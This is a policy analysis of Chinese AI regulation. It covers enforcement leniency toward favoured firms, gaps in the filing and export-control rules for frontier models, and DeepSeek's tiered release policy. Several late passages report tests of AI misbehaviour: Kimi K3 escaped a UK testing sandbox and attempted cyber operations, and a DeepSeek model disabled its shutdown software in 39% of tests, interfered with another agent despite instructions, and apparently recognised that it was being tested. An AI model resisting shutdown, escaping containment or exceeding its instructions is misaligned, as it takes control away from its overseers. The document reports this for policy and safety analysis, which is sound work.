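The same officials and platforms that look for violations by companies also protect companies from their critics. The official aim of the CAC's 2026 campaign against "malicious hyping" of business news is to improve the online business environment and help companies develop. Under the notice, as translated by Sinocism, platforms must act against both posts and accounts that infringe companies' rights. The tasks it sets out are aimed at people who attack companies and don't cover violations by the companies themselves.

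Like the similar 2025 drive, this one can suppress fair criticism as well as extortion. The notice's first target is "negative" information around stock market listings, financial results and product launches, and such information can be true. A platform that can't quickly check a claim about a company has a reason to delete it.

Enforcement in the car industry suggests how far this can go. In November and December 2025 the CAC published two batches of cases against accounts that had criticised or defamed carmakers. According to Bird & Bird's summary, some cases involved false information and coordinated attacks on new models, which could do serious damage. Others involved reviewers who had selected test data to reach misleading conclusions, people who had misinterpreted published financial statements, and posts complaining about prices. A court could decide whether a car review was misleading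 after hearing from both sides, but here the regulator decided, and the accounts were closed or otherwise dealt with under the law and the platforms' own agreements.

This is different from lighter enforcement, because a regulator can protect a company from rumours and still punish it for its own violations. But the two can reinforce each other, because the authorities rely partly on public complaints to find offenders, and someone who finds a fault in a favoured company's new product may decide that posting about it is too risky. None of the cases Bird & Bird describes involves criticism of an AI model's safety, but the translated notice doesn't exclude AI developers, and a model release is a product launch.

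### Deaths at connected firms

The evidence about favoured companies is stronger for physical safety. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied worker deaths at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries, and counted a company as connected if senior executives had previously held government posts. Worker deaths are a useful measure because they are much harder to hide than safety violations, although some accidents go unreported.

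The death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones, depending on the sample. Risky companies may have more reason to hire former officials, so Fisman and Wang also compared companies with themselves as their connections changed, and found the same pattern. This rules out permanent differences between companies, such as one running deeper mines than another, but a company could still have hired a former official just as it began more dangerous work.

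The data on violations suggest how connections might matter. Connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than others in years without a fatal accident, but the same rate in years with one. If connected companies had been safer in the years without a fatal accident, they should have had fewer deaths overall. More likely, inspectors overlooked problems at these companies, or the companies kept inspectors away, until there was a fatal accident.

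The gap in deaths was smaller in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to be promoted. Similarly, research on environmental inspections found that locally important companies lost their extra freedom to pollute once central teams put officials' careers at risk. How lenient officials are seems to depend heavily on how leniency affects their own careers.

This applies only partly to AI. A former local official working as an executive can help a mining company with its local inspectors, while a leading AI developer has support from national policy. National support may be more valuable, but it also brings more attention from the leadership. AI regulators also have no measure as reliable as a count of deaths. If a chatbot company skips a safety test, the public may see no sign of it for years.

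### Sanlu and the missing inspections

The dairy company Sanlu shows what can happen when the state openly checks trusted companies less. From late 2005, a programme for established brands with good records exempted its infant formula from routine government quality inspections. Some suppliers were watering down milk and adding melamine, an industrial chemical. The standard test estimated the milk's protein from its nitrogen content, and melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so the diluted milk could pass.

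In 2008 the contaminated formula killed six babies and made about 300,000 children ill. Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang about the problem in early August, but the city did not pass the report on until September, after the Beijing Olympics. The national inspection agency then abolished the exemption programme, and the agency's head resigned. Courts gave Sanlu's chairwoman a life sentence and sentenced to death two men involved in supplying the melamine or tainted milk.

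Even without the exemption, inspectors might have missed the melamine, because normal inspections relied on the nitrogen test. When the authorities finally tested specifically for melamine, they found it in formula from 22 of 109 producers. The exemption did remove one chance of noticing the problem, and the city's silence added several weeks of delay. A good record under the old tests was also a poor reason to stop inspecting a company, because it couldn't rule out dangers that nobody had tested for.

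### Forbearance, compliance or private settlement?

Few published cases against large AI companies could mean that regulators spare them. It could also mean that large companies obey the rules better, or that regulators settle their cases in private. The number of published cases depends on several steps:

published cases = violations × share found × share punished × share published.

The table uses invented numbers to show how three very different situations can look the same from outside. The first row describes small companies, and the others describe ways a group of large companies might be treated.

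| Situation | Violations | Found | Punished, of those found | Published, of those punished | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 100 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Large companies: forbearance | 100 | 50% | 4% | 50% | 1 |
| Large companies: better compliance | 10 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1 |
| Large companies: private settlement | 100 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 1 |

A researcher who saw only the last column would find ten times as many cases against small companies but would not know why. Large companies may well comply better. Tencent and Alibaba can afford lawyers, moderators and detection systems that a ten-person company can't, and they have more to lose from a scandal.

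Even a rule that treats all companies alike can lead to fewer penalties for large ones. Platform pricing rules that the CAC and two other agencies issued in December 2025 allow authorities to waive the penalty for a minor violation if the company corrects it quickly and it causes no harm. If AI regulators do the same, a company with a large compliance team will often avoid a penalty by fixing the problem the same day, while a small competitor may need a month and be fined.

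Private settlement is also plausible, because the CAC has other ways to influence some of these companies. Its affiliated funds have bought small "golden shares" in companies that run short-video services, including a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance. Zhang says these stakes put a government representative on the board, mostly to oversee content, and can let that person veto decisions such as a merger or stock market listing. She warns against overstating the power of these stakes in practice, but a regulator with a contact on the board can raise a problem without opening a formal case. The two cybersecurity reviews that ended quietly after the DiDi case suggest even formal cases can end without a public explanation.

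Better data could separate these explanations. The CAC already counts the talks, warnings and fines that local offices issue. If it published them by company size and type of violation, outsiders could see whether large companies tend to get a talk where small ones get a fine. Dates would also help, because a delay in acting against a favoured company benefits it even if the final penalty is the same. Large listed companies also have to tell investors about important penalties, so researchers could compare these disclosures with the CAC's announcements to look for cases it didn't make public.

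None of these records would show how often a company breaks the rules without being caught. Measuring that requires testing the products directly, and AI labelling is a good place to start. Providers have to put a visible label on AI-generated content and hide further information in the file, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A researcher could make a hundred videos with each of thirty apps, export them and check for the labels. Repeating the test every month would show which companies broke the rules and how quickly they improved.

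The researcher could then compare the results with the CAC's published cases. If large and small companies left out labels equally often but only the small ones were punished, better compliance could not explain the difference. It would still be hard to tell whether regulators had spared the large companies or penalised them privately. A sudden improvement at one large company, with no public case and no change at its competitors, would suggest that regulators had contacted it privately. If the labels stayed missing for a year, forbearance would be more likely.

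## Which existing powers could be used against a dangerous frontier model?

The Chinese authorities could remove a dangerous AI service from public use fairly quickly. They have much less formal power to make a developer test a model for dangerous abilities or stop using it in its own laboratory. Their most detailed rules on capability are in a draft on exports, published on 16 October 2026, which covers only technology that leaves China.

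The table sets out the main instruments, including two drafts that don't bind anyone yet.

| Instrument | Who holds it | Binding? | What triggers it | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment (2023) | CAC | Yes | Offering the public in China a generative AI service that can shape opinion | The launch or operation of the service | Research, internal use, services only for users abroad |
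| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | CAC and other regulators | Yes, but with no specific duty for developers | Nothing specific | Nothing by itself | Tests, thresholds and penalties |
| National emergency planning | State Council and local governments | Yes, mainly on officials | An incident or a warning of one | Operations that could make the harm worse | Dangers nobody has noticed |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Central government agencies | No | Building or using agents | Nothing by themselves | Companies that ignore them |
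| Agent-safety standard (in drafting) | Standards authorities and regulators | Not yet | Probably, supplying an agent | Supply of agents that fail it | Probably, agents used only in-house |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Commerce ministry | Yes | Transferring a listed technology abroad | Little directly, since it mainly collects information | Use in China, online access from abroad |
| Export-control draft (October 2026) | Commerce and science ministries | Not yet | Transferring a listed technology abroad | The transfer | Use in China, online access from abroad, published technology |

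### Filing begins with the public launch

Filing is the strongest power already in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can delay a launch by not accepting the provider's filing, which may cost the company more than a fine. Under the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, regulators can also inspect a service, and the provider must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

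But Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This research exemption is reasonable, because a university shouldn't need a regulator's permission for every experiment. It has no upper limit, though, so it covers a leading company's most capable model as well as a student's small one, as long as neither is offered to the public.

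### A clause, a plan and rules for agents

The Cybersecurity Law has contained an article on AI since January 2026. In it, the state promises to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article sets no test for developers and has no penalty of its own. Its main use is that an agency writing rules on dangerous capabilities can now cite a national law that calls for AI risk assessment. The same amendments raised the law's top fine to 10 million yuan, for failures such as a security lapse that disables critical infrastructure, but DiDi's fine under several data laws was about 800 times as large.

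China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the hazards officials should prepare for. The plan mostly assigns tasks, and the powers come from other laws. These let local governments restrict the use of equipment after an accident and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. With the State Council's approval, the authorities can also restrict network communications in a particular area. An AI agent that its operators could not stop might well justify such measures. But officials would first have to recognise what was happening, and a local government can't switch off a copy running on a server in another country.

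The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to naming the danger, listing "operational loss of control" as a risk. The phrase could cover a shopping agent that keeps placing orders after its user tells it to stop, as well as an agent that copies itself to avoid being shut down. Only the second comes near catastrophic risk, and a company could take the guidelines seriously while preparing only for the first. Such guidelines also have little legal force, much like the notices that open a Qinglang campaign, so a regulator would need another rule to punish a company that ignored them.

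The mandatory standard on agent safety, which is still being drafted, could be a much stronger tool. Most Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but the law forbids companies from selling or providing products and services that fail a mandatory one. For AI labelling, for example, a mandatory standard describes the labels in detail, and the CAC has already acted against ByteDance over missing labels.

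Much will depend on what companies must show under the new standard. An inspector can easily check that an agent keeps a log and has a stop button. To check that the agent won't work around the stop button, the inspector would have to test it in many situations, including some where stopping would keep the agent from finishing its task.

### The export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

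Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't seem to have adopted the draft by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls it a proposal. That is only modest evidence, because the article reads as if the consultation were still open, so the firm may have written it before comments closed.

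The commerce ministry gave safety as one of its reasons, with its spokesperson citing the need to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control in a question-and-answer text published by IT Home. The catalogue has also served other purposes. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms to it in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property. That seems right, because requiring a licence to export a model's weights protects a valuable secret whether or not the model is dangerous.

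### Three tests for a frontier model

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. The tests are:

- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training;
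- a place in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

No model that Chinese companies have released would currently meet the first test. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models do exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

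A model can pass one numerical test and be far below the other because of a design called "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. One of the Qwen models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual naming convention means 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion in use at a time. Suppose it trained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example. Training would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. A model of the same total size that used every parameter would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶, more than four times the threshold. The parameter test therefore suits Chinese developers, who are short of computing power and often choose the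 cheaper design. ChinaTalk points out that they could also choose a total just under 2 trillion.

The third test is much vaguer. The draft mentions rankings by well-known Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, but doesn't name any of them. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, among other things. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because many people use it, and another because it ranks among the ten safest. A model that ranked eleventh would not meet this test, even if it were more dangerous than anything available a year earlier.

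All three tests are reasonable ways to find valuable models, and very capable models are more likely to be dangerous. But a small model specially trained to help with virology could meet none of them.

### Bans on dangerous cyber capabilities

The bans on exporting cyber technology are closer to a test of danger. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter that they cover AI with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software) and replicating itself. The last two abilities matter for loss of control as well as for crime, because an AI system that can leave its test environment and copy itself elsewhere is much harder to shut down.

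However, the technology must also be able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest it may matter whether a company designed the technology specifically or mainly for such targets. If so, a purpose-built hacking tool is clearly covered, but a general model that is just as good at hacking might not be. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a licence but would not be banned, presumably because defenders use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

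The draft's biomedicine section would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions, but none of the AI entries in Akin's summary depends on whether a model could teach someone those techniques.

In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If these companies offer the same weakened models in China, the proposed export rule has made models safer there too, even though it isn't in force yet.

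The draft is probably one of several causes. American companies had been restricting access to their most capable cyber models for months. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave Chinese developers another reason to be careful. Z.AI carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

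### Registration now, automatic licences later

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user and putting its Chinese owner under foreign control. It also applies to deals already under way on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

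Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that registration is separate from a licence and mainly tells the ministry what companies are exporting. It doesn't mean that an official has approved the export or checked the model for danger. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, and called this an approval. DeepSeek had not released a model above either numerical threshold, so it may have registered because of the ranking test or to be safe.

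The draft is lenient on open-weight models. Companies that publish a restricted technology openly would get an "automatic licence", which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they report. Once a technology is in the public domain, the controls would no longer apply, even if it is an AI technology on the banned list. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

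No procedure for automatic technology licences exists yet, so it's unclear how automatic they would be. Colville writes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor open releases but could later use the system to delay or block them. His example is DeepInfer, software for running AI models more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer might count as core technology of a leading model because it supports one that ranked first for use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. A company in DeepSeek's position would probably ask the ministry before publishing, even if the licence turned out to be a formality.

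The ministries could also refuse an export licence, which would be useful against a dangerous model. But the commerce ministry mainly deals with trade, so it would need help from a laboratory that can test whether a model can escape from a sandbox. It would seek that help only when the model was about to leave the country.

### Could a new standard test for dangerous capabilities?

A more direct route would be to extend the CAC's security assessment from content to capability by changing only the standards. The Interim Measures require an assessment "in accordance with relevant national regulations" (按照国家有关规定) but don't list what it must test. The list of 31 risks comes from TC260, whose 2024 document was replaced by a national standard in 2025 without any change to the Measures. A later standard could therefore add another risk, such as help with biological weapons, without a new law.

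TC260 could restore the 2024 document's warning about self-copying models and weapons, and put it in the part that companies must test. The export draft shows that Chinese officials are willing to set thresholds for self-replication and sandbox escape, which TC260 could use in the standard. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

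The CAC already has the power to enforce such a test for services offered to the public. Before launch, a company would have to show that its model had passed, and the CAC could hold up the filing if it hadn't. The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings.

The test would have to be very different from the current one, which assesses a model's answers to testers' questions. A model might refuse to explain how to make a pathogen but still be able to, and if its weights are open, a user can retrain it to stop refusing. Testers would need to remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do, which takes specialists and more time than checking answers against a list.

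They would also need many more attempts. If a tester asks 50 independent questions about a danger and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 6%. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is about 3 ÷ n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers on that one danger, which is more questions than the whole question bank must contain today. The result would still apply only to questions like the ones asked, and attackers look for unusual ones.

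Changing the standard is a realistic way to make the CAC ask about dangerous capabilities before a public launch. TC260 could require the full test only for the largest models, so that a small company with a recipe chatbot would not have to pay for it. The Interim Measures already call for rules that vary by category and level of risk, and the export draft already has thresholds that could define those levels.

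### Models that a new standard would miss

A standard can change what a company must test, but it can't extend the duty to companies the Interim Measures don't cover. The table shows how filing and the export draft would apply to the same frontier model, depending on how its developer uses it. The table assumes the model meets one of the three tests but isn't on the banned list.

| What the developer does | Does filing apply? | Would the export draft apply? |
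|---|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the public in China | Yes | No |
| Offers online access only to users abroad | No | No |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign customer | No | Yes, with a licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | No, unless it serves the public in China | Yes, probably with an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Only for public services that use them | Automatic licence at release, exempt afterwards |
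| Uses the model only inside the company in China | No | No |

In two of the six rows, neither rule applies. A Chinese company could let customers abroad use a very capable model through its website without filing it in China or getting an export licence. A foreign user could still ask the model for help with a cyberattack on a target anywhere, including in China. Excluding this kind of access makes sense if the aim is to protect the weights, because the user never receives them, but much less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse.

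Internal use is the bigger gap for loss of control, because a system can escape its operators' control before launch. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, although it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. If a similar model did this in a Chinese developer's laboratory before launch, the filing rules would not apply. The general duty to report cybersecurity incidents might apply if the model reached another network, but a company that stopped it before then could treat the result as an ordinary failed test and tell no one.

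Arguably, the lack of a rule seldom stops the Chinese state. The authorities have many informal ways to influence a company, and they can act harshly when the leadership wants them to. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, a security review led by the state planning agency got the deal reversed, according to ChinaTalk. If senior officials believed that an internal model was about to cause a disaster, the company probably could not keep it running by citing Article 2.

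This reply is convincing about the authorities' power to act, but less so about whether they would know of a danger. In the Manus case, officials knew about the deal because it was public. Only the people who test an internal model know its abilities, and it's possible that nobody tests it. The CAC could ask for test results, but it would first need a reason to ask, and a favoured developer has little to gain by volunteering bad news. So the authorities' informal power is most useful after they learn of a danger, and the present rules do little to ensure they learn of it early.

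Closing this gap would take more than a new standard, though perhaps not a new national law. The CAC and the six other bodies that issued the Interim Measures could revise them to end the research exemption for models above a certain size or capability. Developers would then have to report safety test results before using these models widely inside the company. The ministries that promote AI helped write the 2023 text and would probably object that reporting slows research and exposes secrets. Limiting the rule to a handful of companies and keeping the reports confidential would partly address that objection.

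Weights that a company has already published are harder to deal with. The authorities can order Chinese websites to remove the files and stop public services that use them. They can also press the developer to hold back the next version. But people in many countries may have copied the files within hours of the release, and neither a filing rule nor an export licence can recover those copies. Testing an open-weight model is therefore useful only before release. The filing rules don't require a test if a company publishes weights without running a public service in China. The export draft, with its automatic licences, would require the company to report the release but not to show that the model is safe.

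## Has Chinese enforcement begun to turn toward frontier AI risk?

Chinese authorities have described catastrophic AI risks in official documents since 2024, in increasingly specific terms. But they have written few binding rules about those risks, and the AI penalties the CAC has publicised concern matters such as missing labels and vulgar content. The most concrete step so far came from a company, DeepSeek, which on 3 December 2026 published conditions that its most capable models must meet before it lets anyone download them.

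Official commitment can be divided into four levels, from lowest to highest: an official's statement that a risk matters, guidance that companies can legally ignore, a binding rule, and a penalty for breaking such a rule. The table lists the main official steps by date.

| Step | Date | Content on catastrophic risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Sep 2024 | AI that copies itself and seeks power | Guidance |
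| Framework 2.0 | Sep 2025 | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence; weapons misuse | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Guidance |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | Jul 2026 | Human control over AI | Stated concern |
| Foreign ministry statement at the UN | Aug 2026 | Research into a broader AI law | Stated concern |
| Framework 3.0 (unconfirmed) | Sep 2026 | Models that resist shutdown | Guidance |
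| Export registration | Oct 2026 | Reports on listed AI technology leaving China | Binding, but mainly collects information |
| Export-control draft | Oct 2026 | Export bans on some AI hacking tools | Not yet binding |
| Planning agency's statement | Nov 2026 | Faster work on safety standards | Stated concern |

### What officials have said

The most senior statement came from Xi, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to a Reuters explainer carried by NDTV, he said AI should "always remain under human control". Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the speech closed with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control".

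That phrase is ambiguous. Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits DigiChina, passes on a caution from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that "control" here could mean keeping the state's hold on the technology as well as stopping an AI system from going rogue. Zhuang's phrase "technology out of control" has the same ambiguity. Webster still thinks Xi would want to avoid the disasters that AI safety researchers fear. This seems right, since a leader who worries about losing control of chatbots would also worry about losing control of something more dangerous.

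In the same speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI. Webster connects the two messages to an older formula, also found in the 2023 Interim Measures, under which the state puts equal emphasis on development and security. He concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. An official could quote the speech to justify either delaying a risky model or allowing its release.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has been more concrete, but about foreign models. In September he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. So at least part of the security apparatus takes dangerous capabilities seriously. But the natural response to that threat is to defend Chinese networks, and some officials may also see it as a reason to build equally capable Chinese models.

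Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In early November, the state planning agency promised safety standards. Neither statement commits the government to a date, and research into a law can go on for years before anyone publishes a draft.

### The safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, gives the fullest official account of catastrophic risk. It says nobody can rule out that a future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This language is strikingly direct for a committee whose chatbot tests are mostly about content.

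The second version, from September 2025, went further by describing a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquires resources and copies itself, which would presumably leave people less time to react. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC's website later carried an expert's interpretation that, Reuters reported, linked this principle to risks that threaten human survival. This suggests more strongly than Xi's phrase does that people around the CAC have considered loss of control in the sense AI safety researchers use.

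The second version also deals with misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the change in the risks covered a significant evolution, and mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tech360.tv quotes the drafters' warning that openly releasing foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) spreads any flaws more widely, makes them harder to fix and helps criminals train "malicious models".

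None of this is binding. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the framework's scheme for categorising and grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, but also notes that the Party's focus on content risks hasn't weakened.

The national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 seems to count against that prediction, because it dropped the earlier warning about self-copying models and weapons. However, its drafters had probably finished most of the text before the new framework came out. The mandatory standard on agent safety, which is still being drafted, will be a fairer test of whether the framework influences what companies must do.

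There may also be a third version. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that TC260 published it in September 2026 and warned for the first time that the most powerful models can get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. If this is accurate, the important change is that the warning covers what existing models can do rather than what a future AI might do. But Actualno names no source, and the Reuters explainer from the same month describes only the first two versions. The third may have come out after the explainer, but its existence and wording remain unconfirmed.

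### Few binding rules and no public example

The only binding step in the table is export registration, which doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous. Outside testing is still voluntary. According to Reuters, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and the standards' drafters expect outside bodies and researchers to test open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

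The 2026 AI campaign came closer to enforcement, because its first phase covered poisoned training data and the security of open-source models. But the cases the CAC publicised that year were about other things. Its action against ByteDance concerned missing labels, and the seven typical cases from the second phase concerned vulgar, false or sexual material and similar abuses. The tally of 14,000 AI products is harder to interpret, because the CAC didn't give the offence for each product. Local offices may have removed a few products for helping with hacking, for example.

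The CAC did not use these cases to make a public example of a developer whose model had dangerous capabilities. The police, the state security ministry or a local office could have punished one without announcing it, and the CAC ended two cybersecurity reviews quietly after the DiDi case. But other companies learn very little from a private penalty. A developer deciding where to spend its compliance budget would learn from the published cases to check its labels first.

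### Two findings about Chinese models

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Webster cites an analysis in which the American and British governments rated the top Chinese models well behind the top American ones in offensive cyber ability. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations or trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

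The second finding came from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October, the group put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 model through 34 evaluations. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

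These results don't prove that the model would resist its operators in ordinary use. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The model also did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including one involving blackmail. The difference between 39% and 2% suggests that one extra instruction would solve most of the problem if every operator included it, but some won't. The model was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

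Neither the Reuters explainer nor the Geo News article mentions a response from a Chinese regulator to these findings. This is only weak evidence that regulators did nothing, because the Geo News article appeared two days after Fangcun finished testing and the Reuters explainer has one sentence on Kimi K3. A regulator may have responded later or spoken to the companies in private.

The state-run Global Times did cover Fangcun in November, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. In the article, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that the tests were meant to highlight problems common to large models, and did not mean Fangcun had found safety problems specific to DeepSeek. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that safe training is not enough and that models also need outside monitoring while they run. He added that supervision may have to cover the development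 process if AI systems begin to help build their successors.

The CAC's 2026 campaign against "malicious hyping" targets, among other things, negative information around product launches. Fangcun published its findings within about ten days of the model's release, but the interview's friendly tone suggests that officials tolerate this kind of criticism, at least from a domestic group that describes the problem as common to the whole industry.

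### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its new policy on its website. The company describes the policy as an internal framework for managing "systemic risks" from its models, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻)'s *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The four risks DeepSeek names are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

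For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and puts the new model in one of three tiers. The table combines the accounts in IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and in Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
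| L2 | At or above that model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, committee approval, possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Committee approval, and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek assesses each risk separately, so an otherwise unremarkable model could still be in the top tier for one of them. For example, a small model specialised in virology might be L3 for biological risk, even though the export-control draft could miss it. On this point, the company's policy is closer to a test of danger than the government's draft is.

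DeepSeek also separates publishing a model's weights from offering the model online. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model on the website or through the API does not authorise releasing it for download. The distinction makes sense because the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that models intended for download must therefore be tested without those filters. But none of these accounts mentions testing models retrained to stop refusing requests.

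According to Liu Xiaojie, DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do, since a model able to deceive may have no tendency to do so. In Fangcun's tests, for example, the model was equally able to disable the shutdown software in both sets, but rarely did so when told to allow shutdown. The distinction is useful for assessing loss of control but less reassuring about weapons, because a malicious user supplies the intention and needs only the ability from the model.

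The tiers are relative, so the same model can move between them. Suppose that on a test of cyberattack skills the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best model of any kind scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs approval. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, though its capabilities haven't changed. This is reasonable, because attackers who can already download the stronger model gain little from the weaker one. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

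The top tier may also be hard to reach. Webster reports a common view in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. If so, most DeepSeek models would be in L1 or L2 for now. A model could help a novice make a weapon and still fall short of L3 because American models were better at it. DeepSeek's decision on whether to hold back such a model would then depend on its red lines. Actualno says DeepSeek based these mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion.

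A new ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publishing weights in the upper two tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee's members come from management and teams such as security, law and product, and that it can invite outside experts. In effect, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is safe enough. Liu Xiaojie writes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will strictly keep such promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

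Still, the policy could help a regulator. DeepSeek has committed to keeping written records for any model in L3, and the CAC could ask to see them. The rules on generative AI don't require a company to produce such records for a model it hasn't offered to the public.

### Did the state push DeepSeek?

Actualno calls the policy a direct result of a sharp change in Chinese attitudes over the past year. It attributes that change to more autonomous models and to TC260's third framework, but gives no evidence that either led DeepSeek to act. The timing makes some official influence plausible. DeepSeek published the policy seven weeks after the export-control draft, which would require companies to report open releases, and a month after the planning agency promised new standards. Tencent had already cut back the cyber functions of its latest model, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its flagship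 private.

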